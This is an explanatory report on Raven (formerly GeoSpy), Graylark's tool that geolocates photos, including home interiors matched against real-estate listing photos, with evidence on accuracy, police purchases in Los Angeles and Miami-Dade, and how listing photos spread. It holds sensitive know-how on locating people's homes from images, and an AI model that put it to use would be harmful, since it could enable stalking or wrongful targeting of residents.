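# Raven, the police AI tool that locates homes from interior photos

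## What Raven is and how a photo can give away a place

Raven is software that uses what a photo shows to estimate where it was taken. Graylark Technologies, a Boston company, makes it and sells it to police and other investigators. It was previously called GeoSpy. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that police in Los Angeles and Miami-Dade use Raven, and that it can match a single photo of a room to a particular building by comparing the photo with pictures from real-estate and rental listings.

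Much about Raven is not public. Graylark's marketing describes what the software does, its co-founder Daniel Heinen has given interviews, and 404 Media has obtained police emails about it through public records requests, but none of this lets outsiders inspect the photos that Raven searches. In GeoSpy's *Catching a Fugitive in 20 Minutes* (2025), a company article about one arrest, Graylark reports that the tool worked and mentions a "massive proprietary database", but doesn't give the database's size or the tool's error rate.

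### The functions Graylark lists

In May 2026 Glitchwire, a small news site, summarised the three functions that Graylark's website then offered under the Raven name. "Geoestimation" uses the surroundings in a photo, such as vegetation, soil, architecture and sky, to produce a ranked list of regions where the photo might have been taken. "Street Targeting" narrows those results to within metres, even if the photo shows no obvious landmark. The third function compares a vehicle's bodywork, trim and interior details with a database and returns a likely make, model and year. Raven puts all the results from a case on one shared map, along with the investigators' notes.

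Graylark claims its models can get within one to five metres of where a photo was taken in "supported cities". The phrase implies that some cities are unsupported, and that this precision depends on the data the company has already collected for a place.

The only interiors on the May list are those of cars, but accounts of an indoor function date back to when the product was called GeoSpy. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* described software that could give police the address of a home or building, in some cases from an indoor photo with no window or view of the street. Silverman (2025), in *AI-enabled geolocation*, noted that Heinen was using LinkedIn to show off the product's ability to find the location or area of indoor photos.

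So the ability that 404 Media reported in October was probably not new. The absence of indoor search from the list is only weak evidence that Raven lacked it in May, because Glitchwire was describing a company website at second hand and a company can leave a feature off its public pages for many reasons. The list also doesn't show how well such a search works. Graylark's claim of one to five metres was about cities and should not be applied to bedrooms.

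### Metadata, and why removing it is not enough

The easiest way to find where a photo was taken is to check the file's metadata rather than analyze the picture. Phones and cameras write this extra data into each photo file, usually in a format called Exif. It can include the time, the camera model and, if the owner allows it, the GPS coordinates. Anyone with the original file can read it.

Messaging and social media services typically remove location metadata from uploaded photos, according to *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (Bamigbade, Scanlon and Sheppard, 2024), a review of 123 articles. Investigators then have to work from the picture itself. Some images online still carry metadata, however. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a very large collection of web images for machine learning, and found hundreds of thousands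 of files whose metadata revealed times, places or people. About 5.9 percent of the images with precise coordinates also had someone's full name in the metadata.

*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a photo's metadata removes the written coordinates but not the visual evidence used by AI models that interpret images. Hiding one telltale object may not help much either. In one of the paper's examples, a model placed a photo in Columbus, Ohio, relying mainly on a Tiffany & Co. storefront. When the researchers edited out the storefront, the model still answered Columbus based on what remained.

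In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models could locate 525 outdoor photos from around the world. They excluded metadata, famous landmarks and anything else that directly revealed the location. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, placed 25.71 percent of the photos within one kilometre of the correct location and 58.48 percent within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 16.95 percent within one kilometre and 48.38 percent within 25. Broad features of the scene mostly helped the models find the general area, while small, distinctive details were the most useful for finding the exact place.

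Accuracy to within a kilometre is enough to identify a neighbourhood but not a home, and the test included no indoor photos. It does show, however, that people who remove metadata to hide where they were have less protection than they may think.

### Inferring a region versus finding the same place

Software that has only the picture can go about locating it in two ways, and they fail differently.

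One way to locate a room from a photo is to infer the place from general clues, such as electrical sockets, which countries standardise. Aftab, Adams and Scanlon (2025), in *Plug to Place*, built software that finds sockets in photos of hotel rooms and sorts them by type. By their count, only one country uses type H, so a type H socket points to that country, while a type C socket leaves 65 candidates. Neither narrows the search to anything close to a street. But because the method relies on general knowledge of which features occur where, it can narrow down a room's location even if no earlier photo of the room exists.

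Aftab and colleagues report 96 percent accuracy for cases in which the software was at least 90 percent confident of the socket type. They counted an answer as correct if the photo's country uses that socket type, so a type C answer was correct for a photo from any of the 65 countries that use it. The figure therefore does not measure how often the software named the right country. It also comes from 1,212 detections in a set of 44,630 photos, only about one in ten of which showed a socket.

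Larger systems infer a location from many clues at once. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) describes a common design in which developers divide most of the Earth into cells and train a model to choose the right cell for each photo. The estimate is the centre of the chosen cell. The model can estimate a location almost anywhere, but the size of the cells limits its precision.

The alternative is image retrieval, which finds the stored photos most similar to a new one. The new photo, whose location an investigator wants, is the query photo. The stored photos, whose locations the operator already knows, are the reference photos. The software ranks the reference photos by similarity to the query photo and proposes the location of the best match.

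*The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* (Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of travellers' photos of their hotel rooms, assembled to help investigators recognise hotels where traffickers had photographed victims. Given one photo, a program found another from the same hotel, seemingly because of the carpet. An expert may be unable to work out the country or city from a carpet like that, but it was useful here because the collection already contained a photo of it labelled with the hotel's identity.

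Retrieval can be much more precise because a correct match comes with whatever the operator has recorded about the reference photo, down to a street address if there is one. *Learning to Wander* (2026) describes retrieval as the more precise approach but one that requires a huge, dense database and fails where reference photos are sparse. For a tool that searches for homes, the important measure is coverage, the share of homes that appear among the reference photos. If the right home is missing, the software will return the most similar home in the collection as the top match unless its designers make it reject weak matches.

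Raven seems to use both approaches, inference for Geoestimation and retrieval for Street Targeting. *Places & Faces*, a blog post by Bee Maps, which supplies Graylark with street images, supports this reading. It describes an early GeoSpy that estimated a rough location from clues such as trees, cars and street signs, and a later Graylark product, Superbolt, that scans millions of street-level images for small details such as window shapes. The comparison with listing photos, which 404 Media reported in October, is also retrieval, but it matches rooms instead of streets.

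### Why rooms are harder than streets

A street photo often includes a landmark, a sign or at least a row of buildings whose arrangement rarely changes. Photos of rooms have few such clues. Aftab and colleagues list similar layouts, recurring furniture and inconsistent lighting among the reasons indoor geolocation has lagged behind outdoor geolocation. Kamath and colleagues add that outdoor features usually keep a fixed position relative to one another, which software can use to check a match, whereas people can arrange the same bed, lamp and picture in many different ways.

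Rooms that look alike can cause false matches. For another of the query photos in the hotel study, one program's top result was a nearly identical room in a different hotel of the same chain. Homes are more varied than chain hotels, but a developer may put the same kitchen into every flat in a block. A match on that kitchen might be good evidence that the photo was taken in the block, but it wouldn't show which flat.

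Renovation causes the opposite error, in which the software misses a place that is in the collection. Kamath and colleagues show two photos from one hotel, taken before and after building work, that have only a wall lamp in common. Almost everything else in one of the photos looks more like a room in another hotel.

Reference photos are also harder to get for interiors than for streets. Google's Street View and similar projects have photographed streets on a vast scale, and Bee Maps says that a police force that wants fresher images of its area can put out more cameras. Private homes can't be photographed this way. In *Inside 50,000 living rooms*, Liu, Andris and colleagues studied how people around the world decorate their homes, and remarked that the private nature of these spaces had long made such patterns hard to establish. They collected over a million geolocated interior photos from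 a home rental website. Listings are the closest equivalent to Street View for interiors, so it is unsurprising that a tool for locating rooms would use them.

Interior photos carry some regional information even without a matching photo. According to a second-hand summary on Donnelly's personal blog, researchers at MIT's Senseable City Lab analysed more than 400,000 interior images from 80 cities, mostly from Airbnb. Their model named the right city about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for a random guess, so the images clearly reflect local habits of furnishing and building. To narrow the location from a city to an address, the software needs a reference photo of the place itself.

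### What police mean by a lead

Police who use such tools tend to call the output an investigative lead. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Face Recognition Policy Template*, a 2017 model policy for US police agencies, defines a lead as information that could help resolve an investigation but does not imply that police have positively identified someone or that the person is guilty. The template treats a face recognition result only as a lead, which does not, without further investigation, establish probable cause, the factual basis that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant.

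Miami-Dade's sheriff's office has used the same language about Graylark's product. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* quotes an internal email about a pilot in which early tests showed "promise for developing investigative leads". According to Glitchwire, officials there also cautioned staff to treat the results as lead information and to corroborate them through standard investigative methods. Corroboration requires independent evidence. Running the same photo through the software again would not count, because it would repeat any error in the first run.

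Some departments have made this principle a rule. The North Miami Police Department's face recognition policy, *Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System Next*, forbids officers from using the system as the sole basis for probable cause or for an arrest or search warrant. The department is separate from the sheriff's office, and its rule does not cover identifying places.

A correct match between two photos of a room leaves more to find out than a face recognition result, which at least suggests who the person is. The match points to a building, and an officer still has to establish who was in the room and when. The person in the picture may have been a guest, moved out since, or copied the picture from somebody else. Holiday rentals are harder still, since the occupants can change every few days.

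## GeoSpy before the rebranding, in company claims and reporters' tests

GeoSpy began in 2023 as a side project. According to Bee Maps, Daniel Heinen was then an AI research engineer at a defence contractor outside Boston and worked mostly with drones. In *Why America's Heroes Deserve the Most Advanced AI* (2025), an article on GeoSpy's website, Heinen recalls working on Darkpages, a cybersecurity project, with two older brothers in a one-bedroom apartment. 404 Media reported that the team was trying to extract information from profile pictures gathered online, but the pictures no longer had their metadata. Heinen then read a paper on locating photos from their visible content and built his own version in a few days. Bee Maps identifies the paper as Stanford University's PIGEON research.

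Friends weren't particularly impressed. According to Glitchwire, one of the brothers suggested putting the tool on Reddit anyway, and it launched on Christmas Eve 2023.

### From free website to police product

Bee Maps says the free site had more than half a million monthly users within months. Heinen claims it had a million users in the first three months and peaked at two million, with about 120,000 searches a day. These figures come from the company and one of its suppliers, and they don't measure accuracy. Some people were using GeoSpy to cheat at GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street image comes from.

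By May 2024 Heinen had left his job to work on GeoSpy full time. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, was an investor and a customer. In July Heinen told users on the product's Discord server that the company was working on something for law enforcement. In September he called the public site "a demo" and wrote that "the real work is the law enforcement models".

404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate*, published in January 2025, reported that some members of the public on the same server had asked for help stalking specific women. Others wanted to know where a "friend" worked or where certain YouTubers lived. Other members often shut these requests down, and so did Heinen. When one user joked about getting paid to stalk people as a private investigator, Heinen replied, "Not in my server."

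Public access ended that month, one day after 404 Media asked Heinen for comment. Heinen didn't mention the inquiry when he wrote about the closure in August 2025. He said the company closed the free platform in the first quarter of 2025 to concentrate on police and government work, where it saw the most impact, and gave up easy revenue by doing so. Given the timing, the inquiry probably played a part. But the company had been building a police product for at least six months, so the inquiry may have hastened a decision that was coming anyway.

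After the closure, GeoSpy's website offered access to qualified law enforcement agencies, government entities and enterprise users, according to 404 Media. Later in January, The Star's *This AI tool claims to be able to geolocate any photo in* (2025) quoted a longer list from the site that also included investigators and journalists.

Graylark changed GeoSpy's name to Raven in April 2026, according to the product's new web page, *From pixels to intelligence* (2026), where the company writes "Same model. Same team. Same work." In a press release on 12 May, Heinen said that GeoSpy only found locations and that Raven "does a lot more", according to TechIntelPro's *Graylark Technologies Launches Raven Visual Intelligence Platform* (2026). The additions include vehicle identification and scene analysis. If the model is the same, evidence about the last versions of GeoSpy should apply to Raven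 too, but most of the outside evidence concerns the free site that closed in January 2025.

### Tests of the free version

404 Media opened a free account in January 2025 and described three results. GeoSpy correctly identified San Francisco as the location of a picture of a man harassing a woman in a Waymo driverless taxi. Its written explanation cited a visible sign for the Soma Park Inn, which anyone could have looked up. For grainy security footage of the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, it correctly gave the location as probably New York City but was no more specific. For a photo of the Los Angeles fires, it correctly identified coastal Southern California but wrongly gave the location as Huntington Beach, south of the city.

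The tool identified the right city for two of the three photos, and 404 Media didn't report an exact address for any of them. Three photos are too few to calculate a success rate, and all of them showed outdoor scenes. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reported similar precision for the public version, which could usually narrow the search to a few square miles but not to a street or house number.

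Other people's results varied widely. Boing Boing's *I tested GeoSpy's photo location detection skills with my personal photos* (2024) enthusiastically reported that the tool identified a residential street as Los Angeles and a market as Vietnam. Several Boing Boing readers then got much worse results. One reported that GeoSpy got about 0 out of 20 right, even with business names in view. Another found that it attributed lanes in various Australian towns to Melbourne every time. These results don't give a reliable success rate either, because people who reply to an enthusiastic article may be especially keen to report failures, or may pick difficult photos to catch the tool out.

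These results are more useful for assessing GeoSpy's explanations. GeoSpy placed one reader's photo from Evansville, Indiana, in Canada, citing a sign in English and French, but the photo contained no sign. It correctly identified another picture as Rome, but based this partly on cobblestones that weren't there. An investigator could check a claim about a sign against the photo, and should, because the free version could cite nonexistent evidence even when its answer was correct.

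One reader tested GeoSpy on a photo taken inside a Yard House pub in King of Prussia, Pennsylvania. GeoSpy named the right chain but put the pub in Colorado because of supposed rocky mountains outside the windows. King of Prussia has none. The old free tool estimated locations from general clues, so the mistake is weak evidence about a later product that compares rooms with stored photos.

Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also had access to GeoSpy. In August 2025 he told 404 Media that it had been "not very accurate in my experience". Quintin is a critic of the tool, and the article doesn't give the number of photos he tried or the version he used. But he is a security researcher with no stake in selling GeoSpy, and assessments from such people are rare.

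### What the company means by metres

Graylark claimed far greater accuracy once it moved from estimating locations to matching photos. In an April article about finding stolen cars, GeoSpy (2025) put the first version's accuracy at 1 to 25 kilometres and described its estimates as starting points that needed further investigation. Customers wanted to get within a few feet, so the company added Superbolt, which matches street images, and advertised accuracy "as close as 1 meter".

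According to GeoSpy's *Superbolt* (2024), the software compares photos by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their visual features. The company says it trained its model on 46 million street-level images and that the model works despite new paint, renovation and changes in light. GeoSpy offered a public demonstration covering San Francisco but published no error rate.

The April article is more open about the limits. A reference database typically covers a city, county or state, and one city may need millions of images. A user who doesn't know the area must first get a rough estimate and then search the right database. In the article's example, Superbolt found the location of a car pictured in front of buildings in an advertisement on Craigslist, a classified advertising site. The advertisement already gave the city as San Francisco, which was in the database, so the example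 was a fair demonstration of the database search but didn't test the rough estimate.

The later claim of one to five metres describes how close the tool gets when it finds the right place, but not how often it finds it. If a tool returned the exact front door for half of all photos and a house across town for the other half, its maker could still truthfully advertise accuracy to within a metre.

The percentages on Raven's web page don't show how often its answers are right. In one demonstration, a photo of a driveway in Austin, Texas, gets a score of 94 percent for the South Lamar neighbourhood, 87 for Zilker, 81 for Bouldin Creek and 76 for Barton Hills. The scores can't be the chances that each answer is right, because the photo was taken in only one neighbourhood and they add up to 338. They probably measure how well each place fits the photo.

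Raven also returns lists of candidates, and the position of the right answer matters. The top candidate of ten is correct in the page's street example, but the operator appears to have chosen the eighth of ten in the vehicle example. Researchers measure this with top-K accuracy, which is how often the right answer is among the first K results. A system with high top-10 accuracy can have much lower top-1 accuracy, and an officer who goes to the first address on the list depends on top-1 accuracy.

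### The fugitive and other success stories

GeoSpy published its best-known case on 1 August 2025. A man wanted on drugs and firearms charges posted a photo of a car to his Instagram Story. The photo had no GPS data, and it showed a new development with no Street View coverage or recent satellite images. According to the company, GeoSpy compared details such as roof shapes, solar panels and landscaping with its database and returned a street address within seconds. Police had the man in custody within 20 minutes. One detective said, "It was the exact hit."

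The company describes the police force only as a "major metropolitan" department, so outsiders can't ask the detectives what else they knew. They may have had a good idea of which part of the city to search, which the matching tool requires, or they may have had only the photo. The article includes a side-by-side comparison with an image from GeoSpy's database, so the company must have had its own recent pictures of a development that the public maps lacked. That is quite possible, since it buys images from dashboard cameras, but it means the case is an example of unusually good image coverage and doesn't show that the tool can work without it.

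Raven's page has a similar story with different details. An unnamed deputy chief at a state bureau of investigation credits the product with catching a fugitive in under 20 minutes from "a single window photograph". This could be a second case or another version of the first. Graylark says agreements with its partner agencies prevent it from giving names and details.

An older story from Heinen credits the technology with less and may be more informative. He writes that police in the Midwest were looking for a trafficking victim who appeared in an Instagram livestream from a moving car, and that GeoSpy estimated an area from the view through the back window. Local police then found the car with licence plate readers and rescued the victim. If the account is accurate, a rough estimate was enough because police could use separate evidence to find the car within that area.

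Each of these stories, if true, shows that the tool can help in at least one case of its kind. They don't include the two numbers needed to calculate an error rate, which are the number of wrong answers and the total number of searches that produced an answer. At Heinen's figure of 120,000 searches a day, a tool that found the exact spot only once in every thousand searches would still have 120 successes a day, giving the company plenty to publish. The company is also less likely to hear about failures. An officer who gets a useless result may just close the window, and one who visits the wrong house has little reason to tell the company.

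AV, a US defence company, publishes more than this about its rival product, GeoPoint. Its datasheet gives success rates of over 98 percent for the country, over 70 percent for the city and over 50 percent at street level (AV, 2026). These are also a seller's own figures, and they mean little unless the reader knows which photos AV used. But a buyer can at least see that GeoPoint may miss the street nearly half the time.

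### Indoor photos and chatbots

Heinen discussed interior photos before the company advertised that it could locate them. A Discord user asked whether GeoSpy could add images of hotel rooms and car interiors. According to 404 Media's January 2025 report, Heinen answered that it had the ability but that there were potential problems. Asked which ones, he wrote, "Stalking. Mostly that."

In July 2025 Heinen posted a video promoting indoor search, in which GeoSpy returned the address of a property from a TikTok still showing an interior wall. The video is evidence that Graylark had a working demonstration of indoor search more than a year before the October 2026 report. Like the fugitive story, it is weak evidence of reliability, because Heinen chose the clip and could have made sure that the right home was in the database.

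By then Heinen was less inclined to discuss the problems. "It's not my job to play the ethics game," he told Indicator, which published Silverman's interview. He added that elected officials would eventually sort it out. In his view, he should build the best technology his customers asked for.

In the same interview he dismissed general-purpose chatbots as a way to locate photos, saying that using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, was "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". He was selling a specialised alternative. His comparison is most convincing for exact matching, where a specialised tool has a private collection of reference photos that a chatbot can't search. It is weaker for estimating a city or region, a task on which general models have improved a great deal.

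### Independent tests

In the largest outside test of GeoSpy, *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared it with several other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They report that on established photo collections, GeoSpy placed 24.5 percent of photos within one kilometre of the correct location and 52.7 percent within 25 kilometres, while GPT-4o placed at most 19.5 and 46.9 percent. On 20,000 test photos from a collection they built themselves, they report 25.5 and 53.7 percent for GeoSpy.

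Those results fit the company's description of its first version, but there are reasons to doubt them. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they ran GeoSpy on so many photos. Its scores on the new collection are exactly one percentage point higher than on the old ones at all five distances they measured, which would be a strange coincidence. They report an average error of 110.3 kilometres, but by their own percentages more than a tenth of the answers were over 750 kilometres out, and some were over 2,500, so the average should be at least about 145 kilometres. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, unless "average" has some unstated meaning.

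The test also didn't cover rooms, because Liu and colleagues filtered indoor scenes out of their new collection. They finished before the company announced Superbolt.

No independent accuracy test of Raven or of GeoSpy's indoor matching has come to light. GeoSeer (2026), a competitor that compared the two products in July 2026, looked for a credible independent test of one against the other and found none. GeoSeer would have had reason to publicise a poor result for Raven. Its own benchmark has 150 photos, 50 of them of interiors, but is open only to products that anyone can sign up to use, and Graylark offers Raven only to agencies and investigative teams it has verified.

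## What police records show about Los Angeles and Miami-Dade

Police emails are the best public evidence that departments have bought Graylark's software. On 12 February 2026, Joseph Cox of 404 Media reported that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had both paid for access and planned to use it in criminal investigations. These were the first confirmed police purchases. Before then, the only public evidence was the company's success stories, which named no department.

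Cox obtained the emails through public records requests, which oblige a US agency to search its files for documents on a subject and release whatever the law doesn't exempt. Internal emails are usually better evidence than a sales page, because officers write them to get something done rather than to impress anyone. But the emails are incomplete, because an agency releases only what the request covers and people at work rarely write down what their colleagues already know.

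The product appears as GeoSpy in the emails because the February report came two months before the name changed to Raven. The October report that police in both places use Raven came eight months after the February one. Buying the tool doesn't show that police use it, and the evidence of use is better for Miami-Dade, where the sheriff's office has described a pilot.

### One licence for Robbery-Homicide

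The Los Angeles correspondence dates from October 2024, when anyone could still use GeoSpy's free website. A company email acknowledges an inquiry about "our PRO tool", so the LAPD had apparently asked about the paid version. An official in the Robbery-Homicide division wrote back, "Let's start with one seat/license (me)." Heinen quoted $5,000 per user per year, which included 350 searches. The official warned that "any purchase wouldn't be for about a year out".

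At that price, each search costs about $14, and the allowance comes to roughly one search a day. That would be enough for a detective who searches only the few photos that matter to a case, but far too few for someone who wanted to run every picture on a suspect's phone.

When 404 Media first published these emails in August 2025, they showed only that one official was interested. The purchase reported in February fits the official's timetable, but the department may not have bought what the official asked for. An email from 2024 can't show how many licences the LAPD bought, what it paid or which detectives got them.

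The LAPD did not respond to several requests for comment in August 2025, so there is no account from Los Angeles to compare with Miami-Dade's.

Heinen, meanwhile, posted a video that August demonstrating the tool in Los Angeles. The user opens a social media post blaming "sanctuary cities" for a killing there, crops the attached doorbell camera footage to one house and uploads the image. Within seconds, GeoSpy returns coordinates, a property address and a Street View image. Los Angeles is a sanctuary city, so its police can't legally help federal authorities with immigration enforcement. The video shows how Heinen chose to promote the product and suggests that Graylark had reference photos of Los Angeles by then, but it isn't evidence that the LAPD has used the tool, for immigration cases or anything else.

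### The Miami-Dade pilot

The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office was the Miami-Dade Police Department until January 2025. It has 4,616 staff and serves a county of about 2.8 million people, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

Its Cyber Crimes Bureau ran the pilot. According to the email announcing it, GeoSpy could produce leads "by identifying geospatial and temporal patterns". The word "temporal" is odd because none of the functions Graylark lists works out when a photo was taken. The writer may have been using stock language from police analysis. Outsiders can learn from the sentence that the bureau liked its early tests, but not what those tests were.

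The bureau may have come across the product through the Secret Service, a federal agency that investigates financial and computer crime as well as guarding the president. In 2025 Heinen posted a photo of himself demonstrating GeoSpy in a room with a law enforcement logo. The Secret Service told 404 Media that the room was in its Miami field office and that the demonstration was for local police. The Cyber Crimes Bureau belongs to the Secret Service's South Florida Cyber Crimes Task Force, so bureau staff could well have been there. Local agencies didn't answer 404 Media's questions.

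The sheriff's office bought a custom model of the county because street matching needs local reference photos. But the county may already have been in Graylark's system. One of Heinen's demonstration videos, posted by August 2025, briefly shows a menu of places that includes Miami-Dade County, Las Vegas and Memphis. Either the sheriff's office was an early customer or Graylark had prepared the county in the hope of selling it. So "custom" may mean only that the model covers this county, not that the company trained it on the sheriff's own photos.

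Few people at the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office can run searches. The office bought two annual licences, and investigators outside the Cyber Crimes Bureau have to request a search. That includes the detectives with the most obvious use for the tool, because the office assigns child sexual exploitation and internet crimes against children to its Special Victims Bureau. The Cyber Crimes Bureau's own cases are mostly fraud, ransomware, hacked business email and stolen cryptocurrency, though it also examines digital and video evidence for others.

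When requests go through one bureau, whoever runs the searches sees many results and can learn how the software tends to go wrong. The agency can also keep a record of all the searches in one place. But a detective who receives only one address from the bureau may not know that it was the top candidate of ten, or that the second looked almost as good.

Glitchwire reported an instruction to corroborate every lead. Following it might catch some of these mistakes, but officers haven't always followed similar police instructions about face recognition.

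### What the sheriff's office paid

The Miami-Dade purchase had three parts.

| Item | Price | Works out at |
|---|---|---|
| Custom model of the county | $38,000 | about $16 per square mile |
| Two annual licences | $10,000 | $5,000 per user |
| 150,000 extra searches | $37,500 | 25 cents per search |
| Total | $85,500 | |

One secondary report of the purchase gives the total as $85,500,000, which must be a misprint because the items it lists add up to $85,500. The larger figure would be about 7.6 percent of the agency's $1.118 billion budget for 2025–26, an extraordinary amount to spend on a pilot.

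The licences cost the same per user as Heinen had quoted to the LAPD, but the extra searches cost 25 cents each, less than a fiftieth of the price per search under the basic licence. If the two licences came with the usual 350 searches each, the sheriff's office bought more than 200 times its standard allowance.

A pilot seems unlikely to use 150,000 searches, which would average about 410 a day over a year. The sheriff's office recorded 8,468 murders, kidnappings, rapes, aggravated assaults, robberies, burglaries and vehicle thefts in 2025, so it could have run more than 17 searches for each. Perhaps Graylark sells searches in large bundles and nobody expected to use them all. But an investigator could use up a large allowance quickly by checking every photo on a phone, which can hold thousands, or many frames from a video.

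A detective with 350 searches a year has to choose which photos to search, but at 25 cents a search there is little reason not to try them all, including poor photos that are more likely to produce a bad match. To take some invented numbers, if the bureau used a tenth of its extra searches and one in 20 returned a plausible but wrong address, it would have 750 wrong addresses to rule out.

The price of 25 cents per extra search excludes the $48,000 cost of the model and licences. If the bureau ran only 1,000 searches, the whole $85,500 purchase came to $85.50 per search.

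Graylark probably relies on reference images that it already holds or can license cheaply. A city may need millions of them, and spending the county model's entire $38,000 price on just one million would allow less than four cents per image, with nothing left for building the model. Graylark can also sell a model of the same county again to another agency.

### Stated purpose and results

The sheriff's office said its use of GeoSpy was exploratory and aimed at online child sexual abuse cases, and that it had led to no significant breakthroughs or arrests.

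This statement is more informative than any of the company's success stories because it comes from a named customer and goes against that customer's interest. An agency that has spent $85,500 on a new tool would normally be glad to announce an arrest, so the statement is believable. It should lower expectations for anyone who has read only about fugitives caught in 20 minutes.

But this doesn't show that the software fails. "Exploratory" may mean that the bureau ran only a few real searches. Abuse investigations can take many months, and a tool may help with one without producing what an agency would call a significant breakthrough. The county model also suits this kind of crime poorly, because images that circulate online can come from anywhere in the world. A database of Miami-Dade is useful only if the photo was taken there, and detectives would need some other reason to think so, such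 as a local suspect or a rough estimate from the software.

The statement also does not contradict the email about promising early tests. A natural way to test such a tool is with photos whose locations staff already know. It could do well on those and still contribute little to real cases, where the photos may be blurred, tightly cropped or taken in another state.

Abuse often happens indoors, so matching a room to a building could be especially valuable in these cases, and few people would object to police trying. But the purpose the sheriff's office gave could widen. In Los Angeles, the detectives who showed interest work on robberies and murders, which suggests that the market for the tool was never limited to crimes against children.

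Graylark's web page for Raven shows "a burglary case" in progress on a map of the Miami area, but the case looks like an invented demonstration and is probably not a sign of wider use there. One depiction of it has six sources: two photo locations, a vehicle match, two pins placed by the user and an anonymous tip. A screenshot of what seems to be the same case has four photo locations and two pins. Graylark also says it withholds the details of real cases.

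The Cyber Crimes Bureau's entry in the sheriff's annual report lists $2.6 million in restitution for victims but doesn't mention GeoSpy. The report covers other technology in detail. It includes a feature on a self-driving patrol car and says the agency's Real-Time Operations Center connected more than 1,000 cameras, reviewed 16,176 incidents and assisted in 219 apprehensions. The omission is only weak evidence that the GeoSpy pilot achieved little, since the pilot may have started too late in the year to be included, or the agency may have preferred not to publicize it.

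### What the records leave out

Outsiders can't tell how well the tool performs in Miami-Dade because the bureau's number of searches, the addresses that came back, what officers found when they checked them and the photos are not public. The absence of arrests doesn't rule out errors. Officers could have visited the wrong home and questioned the people who lived there without arresting anyone, and the sheriff's statement would still be true.

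The published purchase details don't show that either agency searched with an interior photo. Heinen was promoting indoor search by July 2025, so both agencies may have had access to it, but the $38,000 model could consist entirely of street images.

The records also stop in February. Since then, Graylark has renamed the product and added functions, and the October report indicates that police in both places were still using it. The sheriff's office may have had a success since February or given the tool to more people. Its statement about results describes an early stage of one pilot and is now at least nine months old.

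Better records may exist. An agency that uses Raven's shared case files should be able to count its searches and compare the results with what happened next. Los Angeles may also have a policy document. Techdirt's *LAPD Adopts Some (Weak) Surveillance Tech Reforms* reports that before deploying a particular type of technology, the LAPD must give its civilian commission a detailed proposal that includes what data it will collect on people and how long it will keep that data. If the department wrote one for GeoSpy, it would fill some of the gaps left by a few emails about price.

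Requests for such records can also fail completely. In England, someone asked North Yorkshire Police whether it had used GeoSpy or any similar service, since when, for what purposes, and whether a person always verified the locations. The force would neither confirm nor deny any of it, arguing that an answer could reveal police tactics, help criminals avoid them and invite cyberattacks on the supplier.

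The force did respond when asked whether anyone had been charged on the basis of such a tool. It said that it held no information, and that a location found this way would be useful intelligence but not enough evidence to charge anybody. This answer doesn't show whether the force had used GeoSpy.

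## Listing photos as the reference data

A tool that matches rooms needs reference photos of them, and the most likely source is a photographer working for an agent or landlord advertising the home. The property trade's rules on where those photos go therefore affect which homes a tool like Raven could find, and whether their residents can do anything about it.

### From the photographer to the websites

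When a US home goes on sale, the seller's agent typically hires a photographer and enters the photos and property details into a multiple listing service (MLS). The US has several hundred separate MLSs rather than a national one, according to *New Homebuyers versus Old Listing Photos*, a Homebuying.realtor guide for buyers. Each is a closed network for local agents and appraisers, with its own rules on passing listings to public websites.

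Many multiple listing services (MLSs) follow the National Association of Realtors' *Handbook on Multiple Listing Policy* (2025), the rulebook of the main US trade association for estate agents. Its rules require a residential listing to include the address if the property has one. A service can also require a reasonable number of photos, unless the seller expressly refuses. An MLS therefore holds a large collection of interior photos with an address for each set, which is what a room-matching tool needs.

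Members of an MLS can show one another's listings on their own websites, using a data feed that the service must refresh at least every 12 hours. Members can also ask for data on sold homes going back to 1 January 2012. Portals such as Zillow and Realtor.com receive listings too. According to Homebuying.realtor, the photos soon appear on dozens of sites, and some pass the listing on to other sites, where the listing agent has no control over it.

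However, an MLS can refuse to supply a company directly. Claims Journal's *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed* (2026) reported in September that Zillow had failed to force Illinois's largest listing provider to give it access to data about homes for sale. A small Boston software company presumably couldn't demand a feed either.

### What remains after the sale

Agents and appraisers use photos of sold homes to price similar ones, so an MLS tends to keep them for years. Carl Medford, an estate agent writing for the property news site Inman, complained that someone had removed all the interior photos from a nearly perfect comparison for a new listing. His local MLS, Bay East in California, had just made a rule that it would no longer remove photos from sold listings, though on request it would stop sending the listing to other websites.

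Public sites differ in how many photos they keep after a home is sold. *Get My Home Pics Off the Internet!*, advice from Berkshire Realtors, a local agents' association, says that the association's agreement with Zillow and Trulia requires them to remove all but one photo, typically of the outside. A second group of sites must remove them all.

Those agreements don't always work as intended. SFAR's *What if I've marked my photos as private, but they're still showing*, a help page from the San Francisco agents' association, explains that many sites stop updating a listing once the sale closes. If the agent marks the photos as private after that, the change may never reach those sites. Search engines may also hold copies, because the national policy doesn't require agents to block indexing of the listings on their websites.

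Anyone could also have saved the pictures while the home was for sale. Medford raises this possibility about burglars, but it applies equally to a company building a database. Once the company has its own copy, it doesn't matter how long Zillow keeps the photos up.

### Rentals and Airbnb

Landlords and managing agents advertise long-term rentals on many of the same portals. A landlord may advertise a flat every time a tenant leaves, so a flat whose tenants change often can build up several sets of photos over a decade, while a family house might have one.

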